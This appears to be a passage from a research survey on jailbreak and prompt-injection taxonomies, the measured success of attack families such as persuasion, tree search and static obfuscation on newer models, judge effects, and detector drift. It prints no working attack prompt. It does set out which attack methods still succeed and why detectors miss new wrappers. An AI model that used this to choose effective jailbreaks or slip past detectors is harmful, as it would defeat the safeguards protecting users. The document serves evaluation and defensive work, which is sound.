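They compared eight earlier frameworks and found that none met more than three of the six requirements, while their own met all six. This is unsurprising, since they wrote the requirements for their own purpose. Their taxonomy also seems to fail the fourth requirement, that a prompt's place should depend only on properties an annotator can observe in it. It reintroduces search method as a second dividing principle by separating perturbations an attacker edits by hand for one prompt from those an automated process produces for reuse. Both groups include paraphrases, so the same paraphrase could belong to two different leaves depending on who or what wrote it.

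Prompts that combine tricks are a bigger problem for a rule of one leaf per prompt. Maple and colleagues classify such a prompt by its dominant mechanism and leave it out if none clearly dominates. They stopped revising the taxonomy once every attack they had collected fit exactly one leaf, but excluding the hardest cases makes that easier to achieve. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* kept both the rule and the taxonomy in October 2026, with eight categories and seventeen leaves below the four branches.

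Damianakis and Psounis found that the median benchmark template uses two classes and three techniques, and that about 62% of templates use more than one class. That percentage overstates the problem with single labels, because almost every injection contains an instruction and therefore counts as instruction manipulation. Counting templates with three or more classes is a better test, since an annotator would have to choose between at least two other kinds of trick. By that measure, a single label would be awkward for about 23% of the benchmark templates and 77% of the contest templates.

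Jailbreaks show the same pattern. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, annotators gave most of the jailbreak conversations several labels. They recorded 331 uses of role play in combination with another technique, and no technique appeared alone more than 51 times, so at least 87% of the uses of role play were in combinations. In Zhou and colleagues' table, 31 of the 43 jailbreak methods exploit more than one of the four weaknesses.

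A single label still has advantages. MLCommons (2026) wants different organisations to label the same prompt the same way, and wants to be able to reproduce a set of test prompts. A single label also prevents any prompt from being counted twice. Because MLCommons builds its own test prompts from published attacks, it can apply one trick at a time to the same request and attribute the change in the score to that trick. A test designer who controls the prompts can choose ones that fit the categories.

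Someone who records what attackers send has no such control. Suppose a maintainer collects 100 role-play prompts one year and 100 the next, and 70 of the second batch also use a cipher. If annotators give each prompt only its dominant label, and they consider that to be role play, the counts for both years are identical and the maintainer misses the spread of ciphers. With several labels per prompt, the count for ciphers goes from zero to 70.

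The meaning of "dominant" is also unclear. If it means the most prominent trick in the text, annotators will disagree. If it means the trick that contributes most to the attack's success, the answer can differ between models. For example, a developer might train a model to resist role play but not ciphers. If a prompt used both, the cipher would contribute most on that model, while role play might contribute most on another. An unedited prompt could therefore move to a different leaf because the models had changed.

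Some newer schemes handle mixed attacks differently. *JailBound* (2026), for example, has a flat list of attack types that includes "Compositional / Hybrid Attacks". This list is easy to apply, but if attackers behave as they did in the email contest, most attacks will fall into that category, and its label won't show which tricks they combine.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has a better solution. It calls each single technique a "primitive" and each combination a "composite". Testers fill in the details of a composite to produce a "variant", which they run and score. Each test therefore counts once, as MLCommons wants, and a maintainer can still work out how many tests included a cipher. This requires extra labelling, and someone still has to choose a principle for defining the primitives.

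### Could PIAtlas ever need a seventh class?

Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from the 44 earlier schemes and tried to place each one in PIAtlas's six classes. They mapped 779 to at least one class. The other 709 described something else, such as a goal or a delivery channel. No category required a seventh class, and they present this as evidence, but not proof, that six are enough.

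The exercise did expose a gap in the older schemes. Three quarters of the contest templates used structural spoofing, but only eight of the 29 schemes in the main comparison have a category for it. The schemes from OWASP and NIST (the US standards institute) do not. A company that based its tests on one of the 21 schemes without this category could easily miss a method that attackers favour.

The crosswalk is weaker evidence that PIAtlas will last, because its rules make a misfit almost impossible. Every injection gives the model an instruction, so any text that fails the tests for the other classes counts as instruction manipulation. Categories that describe a channel, a goal or a search method are placed outside the taxonomy and don't count against it. A vague category can also map to several classes at once. For example, "cognitive manipulation", from the security company HiddenLayer,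 could belong to any of five of the six classes. Damianakis and Psounis also designed the classes with the existing literature in view, so the crosswalk doesn't show how well PIAtlas would classify attacks invented later.

In one test, Damianakis and Psounis had a computer sort the benchmark templates into 33 groups without using anyone's labels. They used an encoder, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, and instructed it to represent a text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic. The resulting groups agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40.

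However, two templates that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks landed in the same group only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for pairs picked at random. The groups evidently follow each benchmark's writing style. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to the encoder, and they may be right, but the result gives little evidence that attacks with the same construction form a natural group regardless of source.

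How a taxonomy classifies many-example attacks can show whether its definitions have been stretched. In such an attack, the prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers requests it should refuse, followed by the attacker's real request. PIAtlas classifies this as structural spoofing because the invented exchanges imitate a real conversation, but as instruction manipulation if the attacker removes the speaker labels. This classification makes sense if the attack works by misleading the model about where the text came from. Zhou and colleagues instead assign the attack to three of the four weaknesses they list, including the effect of length on the model's attention.

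Researchers could help decide between these explanations by running the same examples with and without speaker labels and varying how many they include. Structural spoofing would be the right class if success depended on the labels, but it would classify the attack by the wrong part of the text if success depended only on the number of examples. Damianakis and Psounis could then move the attack to obfuscation, which already includes burying an instruction in filler, but they would have to broaden the definition until it fit almost any long prompt, because these prompts hide nothing.

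PIAtlas classifies gradual escalation under social engineering, as a form of "commitment", meaning that a person who has agreed to something small finds it harder to refuse something larger. When an attack unfolds over several messages, annotators label each message separately and treat the order of the messages as delivery. This works when individual messages contain a recognisable trick, but works badly when every message is harmless and the harm comes only from the combination.

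*SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) classifies attacks partly by the structure of the conversation. Some of the attacks it covers spread their signals over separate branches or sessions, so defenders have to link evidence across all of them to detect the attack. One of the conditions Damianakis and Psounis set for a new class is that it must need its own kind of defense, and these attacks appear to meet that condition. They still aren't candidates for a seventh class, because PIAtlas treats the structure of a conversation as delivery. That scope is defensible, but it means attackers could invent a new way to use a conversation without PIAtlas gaining a seventh class.

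Damianakis and Psounis say they would be proved wrong by a change to the text that affects whether the model complies but works through none of the six parts. To look for one, researchers could hold the request, the channel and all six parts fixed, change something else, and see whether the success rate changes. A maintainer who can't run such experiments could freeze the definitions of October 2026, have outsiders label the successful attacks of 2027, and track the share that receive no label except instruction manipulation. That share is about 38% in the benchmarks and at most 4% in the contest. If it rose, and the new attacks were clearly more than bare commands, the default class would probably include attacks that belong in a seventh class.

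## Categories whose attacks have stopped working

A category can stay clearly defined long after its attacks have stopped working. "Requests written in a cipher" covers the same kind of prompt today as it did in 2023, and annotators could recognise one just as easily. But once a jailbreak is public, developers can train the next model to refuse it or build a filter that detects it.

A test made of such old attacks overstates a model's safety, because a real attacker is free to skip them and use something else.

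Success rates of old attacks would probably fall even without safety training against them. An attack gets into a catalogue because it worked on some model, often after its inventor had discarded many that didn't. Some of those successes depended on quirks of that model, so the same prompts will tend to do worse on a different one. A falling success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much safety training has improved.

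### Old attacks on newer models

0DIN, a program that pays researchers for jailbreaks, runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, June 2026) reports how many worked on three Anthropic models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN had finished testing it. Hall doesn't divide the counts by type of attack, so they don't show whether whole categories stopped working or each category lost some of its attacks.

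Newer models don't always do better on old attacks. 0DIN's *claude-opus-4-5* lists 1,065 successes in 30,404 probes (3.5%), and its page for the next model, *claude-opus-4-6*, lists 3,246 in 60,808 (5.3%). Both totals come to exactly 1,382 probes per report, so 0DIN probably used the same probes on both models.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. Every test used the same 60 harmful questions and the same judge to score the replies. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single series.

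The exceptions were small models, some of which resisted attacks better than larger ones did. Huang and colleagues explain that the small models couldn't follow the more complicated attack prompts and gave muddled or irrelevant answers. If a category's attacks seem to have stopped working for this reason, they could work again on a more capable successor.

The way Huang and colleagues made the prompts may also have exaggerated the decline. Where a method needed a model to write or tune its prompts, they used Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o-mini, released in 2023 and 2024, and they apparently sent the finished prompts to all 12 models. Several of the 11 methods are adaptive, meaning that the attacker revises the prompt after each refusal, but they become static when a tester replays the final prompt on another model. Some of the decline probably comes from using prompts that fitted older models.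 Measuring how much would require letting each method adapt to each model.

### Success rates by family

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence compared static and adaptive attacks on the same models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack:

- Static obfuscation applies six fixed transformations to each request and takes no account of the reply.
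- Persuasion has an attacking model rewrite the request once, using the kinds of argument that people use on each other.
- Iterative refinement has the attacking model rewrite the prompt after each refusal.
- Tree search develops several rewrites in parallel and drops the weaker ones.

Five judge models from five companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four of them agreed.

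| Family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% (235 of 7,826) | 0.42% (33 of 7,826) | 7.63% (597 of 7,826) |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% (333 of 4,346) | 4.70% (177 of 3,766) | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) | 8.75% (685 of 7,826) |

The two rates for iterative refinement cover different subsets of the requests, so they are only roughly comparable.

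An attempt also means different things in different rows. In static obfuscation it is one transformed prompt, and each request gets six of them. In tree search it is a whole search, which can involve many prompts. Counting by request makes the gap smaller, but it is still large. The 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 can involve at most 80 requests, or 1.0% of the total, compared with 8.5% for tree search. For Fable 5, static obfuscation succeeds on at most 0.2% of requests, compared with 5.0% for tree search.

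An attack family that has stopped working can greatly lower an overall success rate. Static obfuscation made up 70% of the attempts against Opus 4.8. The overall success rate, total successes divided by total attempts, is 2.0%, while the plain average of the four family rates is 4.8% and the most effective family reached 8.5%. Franco avoids the problem by comparing the three models only on tree search and persuasion, the two families that all of them faced in full.

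Franco's data show that six well-known obfuscating transformations almost never work on two Anthropic models if nobody adjusts them. This is narrower than Franco's conclusion that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models. Franco didn't test attackers who change the obfuscation after each refusal, and they might do better.

The static family also includes a ready-made role-play template, while in the persuasion family the attacking model writes new role play for each request. A catalogue with a single role-play category would group the two together. The old templates could fail almost every time while new role-play prompts still worked, and a tester who sampled only the old ones would report that the whole category had stopped working. Maintainers could guard against this by recording whether each example is a fixed template or a prompt written for a particular request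 and model.

Fable 5's low rates are partly due to empty replies. In the tree search and persuasion runs, Opus 4.8 returned some text 91.0% of the time, Fable 5.1 76.4% and Fable 5 56.1%. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded almost as often against Fable 5 (9.7%) as against Opus 4.8 (10.1%). An empty reply stops the attack, but it doesn't show what the model would have written if the attacker had got past whatever blocked it.

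A low attack success rate can even come from a different model than the one named in the results. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, independent testers found that Fable 5 refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some published results for Fable 5 may therefore reflect a filter or Opus 4.8's answers.

### The return of persuasion

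Persuasion rarely worked on Fable 5. It succeeded in 33 of 7,826 attempts, and never on requests about privacy, cybersecurity or intellectual property. A maintainer with a limited budget might reasonably have dropped it from the test. Against Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, it succeeded 597 times, or 18 times as often. The success rate rose from 0.5% to 15.7% for requests about crime and fraud, but reached only 1.2% for cybersecurity. A single rewrite with no feedback was now nearly as effective as a full tree search.

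Part of that increase may come from the attacking model, which writes the persuasive text in this family. Franco used a newer one against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, but gives three reasons to think this doesn't explain the whole increase. The two attacking models are similar in size. A better attacker should have raised the rates for all families by about the same factor, but the rate for tree search changed much less than the rate for persuasion. Tree search's success rate on child-safety requests also fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker wouldn't cause.

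The argument about equal increases is weaker than it looks. Franco's own table shows a rise from 9.7% to 12.1% under tree search, although Franco says the difference disappears once empty replies are excluded. There is also no reason to expect equal increases, because tree search gets several chances to repair a badly written prompt and persuasion gets one, so the writer's skill should matter more for persuasion. Empty replies explain only a little of the rise, since the rate among answered prompts still went from 0.69% to 9.50%. Franco hasn't run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would show how much of the increase is real.

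Anthropic's own tests had similar results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that internal reviewers found the new model somewhat more susceptible to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For instance, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist if the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. In a test of single harmful requests, without Anthropic's production safeguards or a system prompt (the standing instructions an application gives a model), 5.3% of Fable 5.1's replies gave harmful help, compared with 3.1% of Fable 5's. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, the rate was about 0.5% for both.

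An increase from 3.1% to 5.3% is much smaller than an eighteenfold one, but the two tests measure different things, since Franco's attacker rewrote every request to be persuasive. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model and backtrack to try another approach. With the safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. This is consistent with Franco's results, because all the tasks involved hacking, and Franco also found low rates for both models there. Based on both sources, Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but how much easier is uncertain.

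Persuasion may be especially hard to eliminate because it has no fixed wording for a filter to recognise. Lennart Meincke, who studies the subject at the Wharton business school, told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, in 2026 that "people can jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques." A model trained to refuse thousands of persuasive prompts can still be vulnerable to new ones, or lose some of its resistance in the next round of training.

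The usual release checks could miss an attack like this one if it started working again. Cisco suggests holding back a model if it gets worse on the three most effective attack procedures. In a catalogue of dozens of procedures, one that had worked 0.42% of the time wouldn't be among those three. To notice that it was working again, a tester would have to keep running at least a small sample from every dormant family.

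### Declines that come from the measurement

A family of attacks can also appear to stop working, or to start working again, because testers have changed how they measure success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the replies in three ways. One attack, which translates the request into a language with little training data, had a success rate of 96.0% when a program counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 62.7% when a trained classifier scored the replies, and 2.7% when a language model used the published StrongREJECT criteria to judge whether the answers were specific and convincing. The attack ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third.

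The low figure is easier to believe because when Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's replies, 31 had only translated the request back into English. Suppose a catalogue recorded 96% for this family in 2023, using the phrase counter, and 2.7% in 2026, using the language model. The attacks would seem to have almost stopped working even if the attacked models had not changed.

Replacing an older judge can also raise the measured success rate. An attack that sets the request in a fictional scenario scored 0% with the classifier as judge and 37.3% with the language model. Persuasion scored 6.7% and 52.7%, so a tester who relied on the classifier could have dismissed the family that had the highest success rate under the language model.

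Even an upgrade to the judge's underlying model can change the results. Huang and colleagues had people label 330 replies to jailbreaks, after removing the obvious refusals. The accuracy figures they report imply that people counted about 22% of the replies as successful jailbreaks. GPT-4o-mini flagged only about 8% when it used the StrongREJECT instructions, but about 92% when it used those of another published test, JailbreakRadar. When Huang and colleagues gave the StrongREJECT instructions to the more capable GPT-5.1, it correctly identified none of the successes. They think the better model applied already strict criteria even more strictly.

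A maintainer who upgraded the judge between two releases could wrongly conclude that every attack family had stopped working. Saving the old replies and rescoring them with the new judge would reveal the mistake.

Franco kept every judge's verdict, which makes it possible to check how far the comparison of models depends on the four-of-five rule. These are the rates for tree search and persuasion combined:

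| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5.1 does worse than Fable 5 under every rule, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the rise. But whether it does worse than Opus 4.8 depends on the rule.

The measured success rate depends on the number of tries as much as on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. With one reply per request, all three scoring methods gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 replies per request, counting a request as a success if any reply passed, the rates were 100% for the phrase counter, 80% for the classifier and 50% for the language model. They also read the replies themselves and put the rate at about 42%, which they call an informal estimate.

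Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking. On another model, Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat the fictional-scenario attack by 64% to 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one and allowed the fictional-scenario attack five replies instead of one. The rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. Anyone who compared only the two rewriting scores might wrongly think Vicuna's developers had fixed the problem.

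Repeated attempts also make it harder to conclude from a very low success rate that a family of attacks has stopped working. Static obfuscation had a 0.17% success rate against Opus 4.8. If every request had that chance of success on each independent try, 100 tries per request would succeed at least once for about 16% of requests. If a few requests succeed every time and the rest never do, more tries add nothing. The average is the same in both cases, so a tester would have to repeat the failed prompts to find out which case is closer to what happens.

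### What an average of three families can show

An average success rate can mislead even when the judge and the number of tries stay the same. In an invented example, three families of attack succeed against a model 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. A year later the developer has trained a new model on published attacks, and the rates are 1%, 1% and 20%. The testers then discover a fourth family they had left out, which succeeds against the new model 30% of the time.

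| Measure | Old model, three families | New model, three families | New model, four families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the family rates | 33.3% | 7.3% | 13.0% |
| Most effective family | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| At least one family works, if they are independent | 71% | 22% | 45% |

The average success rate of these three families, weighted equally, fell from 33.3% to 7.3%, but that doesn't support the claim that the new model is four or five times as hard to jailbreak. The whole improvement came from two families, and the third works as well as ever. An attacker who picks the best of the three methods now has a 20% chance of success, down from 40%, so the risk from that attacker has halved.

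The 13.0% describes the new model more completely than the 7.3%, but the average rose because the testers added something they had missed, not because the model got worse. Splitting one of the dead families in two would lower the average for the original three from 7.3% to 5.75%, again with no change in the model.

The testers also can't compare the 13.0% with the old 33.3%, because nobody ran the fourth family on the old model. If that family would have succeeded 30% of the time there too, the old average for four families would have been 32.5%, and the developer fixed the model's weakness to two families but overlooked the fourth. If it would have succeeded only 2% of the time, the old average would have been 25.5%, and the new model has become much more vulnerable to one kind of attack, as Fable 5.1 seems to have done with persuasion. The average falls to 13.0% in both cases, so the testers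 can tell them apart only by running the fourth family on the old model, if the developer still makes that model available.

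## Detectors trained on past attacks

Developers train most detectors on labelled prompts from a past period and then use them on later prompts. A detector may miss attacks that use tricks that weren't in its training data. Classifications that were once correct can also become wrong if the company that runs the detector changes its rules about what to block.

### Changes in the prompts and changes in the labels

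Both problems are forms of concept drift. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define it in terms of an input x and its correct label y. For a jailbreak detector, x is a prompt and y is either "jailbreak" or "harmless". Concept drift has occurred between time 1 and time 2 if the probability of any such pair has changed:

P₁(x, y) ≠ P₂(x, y)

This probability is the product of two others:

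P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each prompt turns up, and P(y | x) describes which label is correct for a given prompt. Either or both can change. Lu and colleagues call a change in P(x) alone virtual drift. A change in P(y | x) is usually called real drift, according to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023). *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) takes the same distinction from a 2014 survey led by João Gama.

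Virtual drift occurs if users switch from role play to ciphers. A request for weapons instructions written in a cipher was always a jailbreak, so its correct label hasn't changed, but the detector now receives many more prompts of a kind that was rare in its training data. Despite the name, this can make the detector less accurate unless it has already learned the correct label of every possible prompt.

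Real drift would occur, for example, if a company allowed users to request an extremist's speech for a history lesson and later decided to treat that framing as a jailbreak. The correct label for the same prompt would change, even if users sent it as often as before.

The two kinds of drift need different alarms. A program can detect a change in P(x) by comparing this month's prompts with last year's, without knowing which are jailbreaks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes such an alarm, which signals when a model's internal representations of incoming attacks have changed enough to warrant recalibrating the detector. If only P(y | x) changes, comparing prompts can't reveal it, because the prompts look the same as before. The largest group of alarms that Lu and colleagues reviewed tracks the classifier's error rate instead. These alarms can catch both kinds of drift, but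 they need correct labels for recent prompts.

### How a new definition changes the labels

Revising a taxonomy can change P(y | x), the probability of a label given a prompt, even if no attacker does anything new. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) relabeled a public collection called JailbreakHub because they wanted only universal jailbreaks, meaning wrappers that work with any harmful request. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 listed jailbreaks. They dropped 1,036 as role-play stories built for one purpose and checked the rest by hand. Only 938 of the 2,674 (35%) qualified, though the paper also gives this total as 900.

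Some of the other 1,736 prompts were plain labelling errors, such as harmless prompts, but many were jailbreaks under the broader definition. Piet and colleagues discarded all of them. Had the prompts been kept as harmless examples, a detector trained on the old labels could have appeared to raise up to 1,736 false alarms, even though neither the detector nor the prompts had changed.

Splitting a category has a smaller effect. If a maintainer divides "role play" in two, a detector that names the technique needs new labels, but one that only separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts doesn't. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added three attack types to an earlier taxonomy of prompt injections on web pages: fake policy updates, fake verification requests and attempts to override the user's preferences. These types account for 3,176 of its 38,675 attacked pages, or 8%. A classifier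 trained on the earlier taxonomy couldn't name the attack type on any of those 3,176 pages correctly, even if it recognised every one as an attack.

### A detector frozen in early 2023

Piet and colleagues built their benchmark to measure the effect of changing prompts, and assumed that P(y | x), the probability of a label given a prompt, stays fixed. The benchmark has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it unchanged on the following nine.

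Its miss rate, the share of jailbreaks it failed to flag, rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Out of every 10,000 jailbreaks, it missed 20 at the start and 550 at the end. The 5.5% is for the last month only, and the average over the whole period was lower:

| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Missed, whole period | Missed, last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.1% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
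| Never retrained | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Piet and colleagues repeated the whole-period test ten times and report a margin of ±2 percentage points for the detector that was never retrained. They ran the last-month test once. The difference between 4.2% and 5.5% could therefore be chance, but the rise from 0.2% is harder to explain by chance.

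A detector can miss a larger share of jailbreaks over time without getting worse at catching any particular kind. Suppose it misses 0.2% of familiar attacks and 53% of a new kind. Once the new kind makes up a tenth of all attacks, the overall miss rate is 5.5%. A maintainer who records misses by category can see which attacks to add to the training data.

The false alarm rate matters as much, because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them at a rate of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. A company has to choose the detector's threshold in advance, using the harmless prompts it has. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the same threshold can produce a very different false alarm rate when ordinary traffic changes, or when the company chose it using curated prompts that don't resemble what real users write.

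### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The first remedy that Piet and colleagues tried needed no human labels after the first month. Each week, they used the current detector to label that week's prompts, treated those labels as correct, and trained a new detector on everything collected so far. This cut the miss rate over the whole period from 4.2% to 0.3%, the same as when they supplied the true label for every prompt.

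It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so one week's detector still recognised nearly all of the next week's attacks. How Piet and colleagues built the data may also have helped. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 wrappers, so each wrapper appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request each time. A detector that recognised a few copies one week could learn the wrapper and catch the rest later. If attackers rewrote the wrapper for every request, the detector would have less repetition to learn from.

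The remedy failed when the first detector had too little training. These are the miss rates over the whole period, with 1% of harmless prompts flagged:

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
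| One week | Every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

With only one week of human labels, the retrained detector did worse than one left unchanged. If a detector labels a new jailbreak harmless, the next version trains on it as a harmless example, so the error can persist or spread.

Retraining on the wrong prompts caused a similar problem. To save computing time, Piet and colleagues retrained only on the prompts the detector was least sure about. The miss rate was 2.2% with the least certain half of the data and 3.2% with the least certain tenth. Both were worse than the 2.0% without retraining, probably because the detector's own labels are least reliable for those prompts.

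Self-labelling doesn't help against a sudden change either. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the data, and it caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. Retraining the detector on its own labels would have treated about nine in ten of these prompts as harmless.

### Trying a suspected wrapper on other requests

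Piet and colleagues designed their second remedy, active monitoring, for attacks that look like nothing in the training data. It checks what a prompt does, in three steps:

1. A moderation tool reads the model's reply and passes the prompt on only if the reply is harmful.
2. A language model separates the wrapper from the harmful request inside it.
3. A program puts ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it labels the wrapper a jailbreak.

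The program inserts ten different requests because only a universal wrapper should produce many kinds of harm. A prompt written for a single purpose often gets the same harmful answer whatever the request.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 81.5% of all attempts. It did worse than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks but much better on the unfamiliar ones, catching 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts.

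The method can't prevent the first harmful reply, because it has to read that reply before it starts. It misses jailbreaks that work for only one request, and wrappers so long that they fill the small model's memory. It also missed some computer-generated attacks because the language model in the second step couldn't separate strings of nonsense from the request. In practice, it is also likely to miss wrappers that work on a company's large model but are too complicated for the small one to follow. It raises false alarms when the small model answers harmful requests that contain no jailbreak.

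Active monitoring also conflicts with the assumption that P(y | x) is fixed. If a jailbreak is defined as a wrapper that gets harmful answers, the correct label depends on the model. Once a developer trains the model to refuse a wrapper, the same text is no longer a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming the protected model doesn't change, but companies replace their models several times a year.

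Piet and colleagues suggest combining the two remedies. Analysts would use active monitoring to find new kinds of jailbreak, then add examples of them to the detector's training set.

### Newer data with dates

The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% comes from a simulation of 2023. Nobody recorded how often people used each wrapper, so Piet and colleagues estimated it from votes on JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and rated jailbreaks. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half of the draws imitated novices, who tend to pick the jailbreaks with the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who follow those gaining votes fastest. They also dated each wrapper from the day its votes peaked, although people could have used it earlier.

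The benchmark covers single messages that people wrote by hand, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector. That assumption probably makes detection look easier than it is. When Chen and colleagues replayed unchanged web injections against seven AI agents, the injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 63 times, they succeeded on 31% to 95%. Those figures are for agents, not detectors, but an attacker who can see that a detector has blocked a prompt can revise it in the same way.

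Chen and colleagues also have the largest of the newer sets of dated attacks, with 30,552 distinct injections that a company's browser agent encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The share of injections that used "role manipulation" rose from 21.4% in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. New combinations of attack type, goal and place on the page appeared in every quarter of 2026, 133 in all.

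Chen and colleagues describe the attacks as continuing to diversify, but new combinations became rarer, falling from one for every 48 injections in the last quarter of 2025 to about one for every 102 in each of the next two quarters and one for every 198 in the third quarter of 2026. The true number of combinations may be higher, because the company collected only pages that its own classifier or a list of 25 text patterns had picked out, and so missed any injection that neither recognised. They point out that researchers could use the dates to test a detector on attacks that came after its training, but don't report such a test.

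*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a working product. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, a security company that put a new detector into production on March 30, 2026. Over the next three months, the researchers chose six threats that the detector had missed. Three were jailbreak techniques, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three were kinds of harmful content that the detector's training hadn't covered, such as help with gambling. If Sangfor had always wanted to block gambling requests, only the prompts had changed, but if it used to allow them, the labels had changed too.

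They scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The March version scored between 22 and 84 out of 100 on the six threats, while a version retrained on all six scored between 96 and 99. But the two versions differed by about 3 points at most on six public benchmarks, so a customer who looked only at those benchmarks would have seen little reason to update. The low scores don't show how fast detectors decline in general, because Ming and colleagues picked these threats for having been missed by the March version.

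A detector can also fail by flagging too much. The March version caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. On gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful requests.

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, a detector that retrains itself when prompts look unusual. It never retrained for two of the new threats, false claims about territory and false advice that could cause injury, because the text looked ordinary. At Sangfor, people confirm each new threat before retraining begins. This takes about two hours of staff time per threat but keeps the detector from training on its own mistakes, which is why self-labelling failed in the 2023 data.

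### Testing in date order

Mixing old and new prompts at random can hide all of this in a test, because the detector then trains on some attacks from the same months as the test. A detector in real use can't train on attacks that haven't happened yet. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, found this fault in research on Android malware, where published F1 scores of up to 0.99 (on a scale of 0 to 1) made the problem look solved. They argue that every training example should be older than every test example, and that the test should contain a realistic proportion of malware to harmless apps.

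They also proposed a measure called area under time. The tester scores the detector at regular intervals after training and averages the height of the curve that joins the scores. For scores s₁ to sₙ, this is

AUT = [(s₁ + s₂)/2 + (s₂ + s₃)/2 + … + (sₙ₋₁ + sₙ)/2] / (n − 1)

Suppose one detector scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.80 and 0.78 in four successive quarters, and another scores 0.99, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78. Both start at 0.99 and end at 0.78, but the first has an area under time of 0.885 and the second 0.825, because the first stayed accurate for longer. A tester should also report the latest score, because it can't be worked out from the area alone.

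Date-ordered tests need dated prompts, and most collections of jailbreaks don't have them. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) presents 445,752 jailbreak prompts, which it calls the largest public collection. The dataset lists each prompt's source and tactic, but not its date. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that no way of splitting a single snapshot can reveal drift. Researchers can sometimes recover dates afterwards. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used archived copies of web pages from 3, 6 and 12 months earlier to check whether an injection was already there.

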